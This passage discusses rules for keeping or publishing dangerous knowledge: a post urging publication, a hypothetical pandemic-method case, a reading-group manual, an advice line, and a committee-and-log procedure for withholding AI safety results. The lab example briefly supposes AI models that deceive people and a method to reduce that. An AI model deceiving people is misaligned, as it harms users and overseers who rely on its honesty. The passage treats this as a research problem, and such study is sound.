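*My Mental Model of Infohazards* proposes the opposite rule, that anyone who has a dangerous secret and knows or strongly suspects that someone else has it too should warn the government and then publish. The rule depends on the premises that secrets always get out in the end and that nothing can be very dangerous once everybody knows how it works.

The rule would solve the problem of checking, because everyone could examine every claim. It also responds to the author's reasonable fear that governments and large companies would keep powerful language models to themselves and use them to manufacture public support for atrocities.

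In the discussion of the post, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputed the second premise with a hypothetical case. An expert finds an easy way to make new pandemic viruses with widely available equipment and warns the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Staff there reply that they have worked on pandemic defence for decades and won't finish soon. Publishing the method would then let many more people cause a pandemic, without giving anyone a new way to stop one.

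The author first suggested waiting 90 days, as in computer security, if the agency wouldn't engage seriously. If it did, the author would wait as long as officials asked, unless they seemed to be stalling to gain an unfair advantage. The answer became "90 days, plus or minus a few decades", so the wait no longer had a fixed end. The author eventually agreed that the original post had left out something important.

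Another commenter offered a better argument for a similar conclusion. If secrets always get out, a danger that nobody can prevent will destroy everyone whatever the discoverer does. The discoverer should therefore assume the danger is preventable and warn the people who could act. But this argument ignores the time that even a temporary secret gives defenders.

Requiring that someone else know the secret also gives little protection. When people using similar AI models are likely to have similar ideas, almost any discoverer could strongly suspect that someone else has had the same one.

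### A manual, an advice line and a closed forum

A manual can show outsiders the standard people use to decide what to keep secret, though not the secrets themselves. Bakerlee and Alexanian advise discussion groups to use well-known historical cases rather than invent new ways to cause harm. They also list subjects that seem safe to discuss, such as the horsepox paper or an imaginary virus whose biology nobody tries to work out. Anyone who thinks the list is too cautious or too permissive can dispute particular items.

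The list covers only part of what people need to know. The governance post's author pointed out that the manual was written for reading groups and doesn't say what people can safely put in a blog, a shared document or a question to a chatbot. Alexanian replied that some people they respected would find the advice too secretive, while others would worry that discussing infohazards so much draws attention to them. Others would prefer formal rules to advice about how to change the subject politely.

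Bakerlee and Alexanian also provide something close to the advice line the post proposed. Newcomers can contact Bakerlee anonymously through a form, though according to the manual, they should leave out sensitive details until they can talk more securely. Bakerlee worked at Open Philanthropy, so a newcomer who thinks the foundation is too cautious might hesitate to tell him so. Alexanian, who doesn't make grants in the field, is the better person to ask. An advice line run by someone who doesn't make grants would avoid the problem.

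A closed forum would let vetted members criticise one another's reasoning, which a manual or an advice line can't do. But if the same few people choose the members, the forum may repeat their mistakes.

One commenter suggested inventing a fictional hazard and asking experts to show how they would handle it. A variation could test Millidge's claim by giving reviewers an unlabeled mixture of new ideas and obscure published ones, and counting how often they called a published idea a dangerous secret. If they did so half the time, outsiders would have good reason to discount their other warnings, without learning any real secret.

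### A named committee and a public log

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes the most detailed procedure. Each restriction must be approved by a committee that includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study, and at least one outside expert. If the necessary knowledge is proprietary, a company can use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, but it still needs a named external reviewer when it claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk.

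The committee completes a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm to expect;
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the danger;
- which level of disclosure to apply, from full publication to delayed release;
- when, or under what conditions, to reconsider.

If any part is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction.

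A hypothetical laboratory has found a way to train AI models to deceive people less. The method includes a shortcut that the laboratory believes would halve the cost of training any model, so it wants to publish its results without the shortcut. The committee decides that rival companies could use the shortcut to build powerful models sooner. It lets approved outside teams test the complete method in confidence and agrees to reconsider in a year. The table shows what a stranger could then learn.

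| Question | What the stranger could learn |
|---|---|
| Is the laboratory withholding anything? | Yes, the log says that it is withholding some training code |
| Who decided, and until when? | The log gives the members' names and the review date |
| Does the method reduce deception? | The log doesn't say, but the outside teams could publish a verdict |
| Does the shortcut really halve the cost? | Only the committee and the outside teams could find out |
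| Is the shortcut new? | Nothing, unless someone who has seen it recognises it |

The outside teams matter more than the log. If the models still deceive people, the teams can say so without describing the shortcut. The log mostly makes the decision easier to challenge. Someone reading it could point out that the review date has passed or that the external reviewer is an old friend of the lead researcher. Without seeing the shortcut, they would find it much harder to argue that the committee had exaggerated the danger. But a formal challenge would bring in a second committee that could look at the shortcut and independently check a well-founded suspicion.

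The log also reveals to rivals that the laboratory has training code worth hiding. Using broad categories or publishing entries in batches would reveal less.

The form has no question about whether the idea is already public, although overlooking this was the mistake Millidge saw most often. It also has no question about what the world would lose if the material stayed secret. In this case, other laboratories might need the shortcut to afford to train their own models to be honest. The procedure also has no rule for what happens if the three members disagree. Under the assumptions used earlier for the unilateralist's curse, they would release a harmful result about 40% of the time if any one of them could force a release, and about 7% of the time if they decided by majority vote.

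Nobody has yet shown that the procedure works. The paper reports a trial of a related scoring system on eight published papers, three of which a second person also scored, but no test of the committee. In a separate pilot with ten alignment papers, none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but it is a useful warning that others may not check a result even when publication allows them to. A laboratory that adopted the procedure alone would also take on burdens that its rivals avoided, so the paper recommends that conferences, funders and regulators require it.

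With little extra work, the committee could let outsiders judge its record by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each completed form, then releasing the form at the review date if it were safe by then. Each form would include a prediction, for example that nobody else would publish the shortcut within two years. If a laboratory released 20 forms and 15 described ideas that were already in the literature when the committee met, outsiders would have good reason to doubt the laboratory's next claim.
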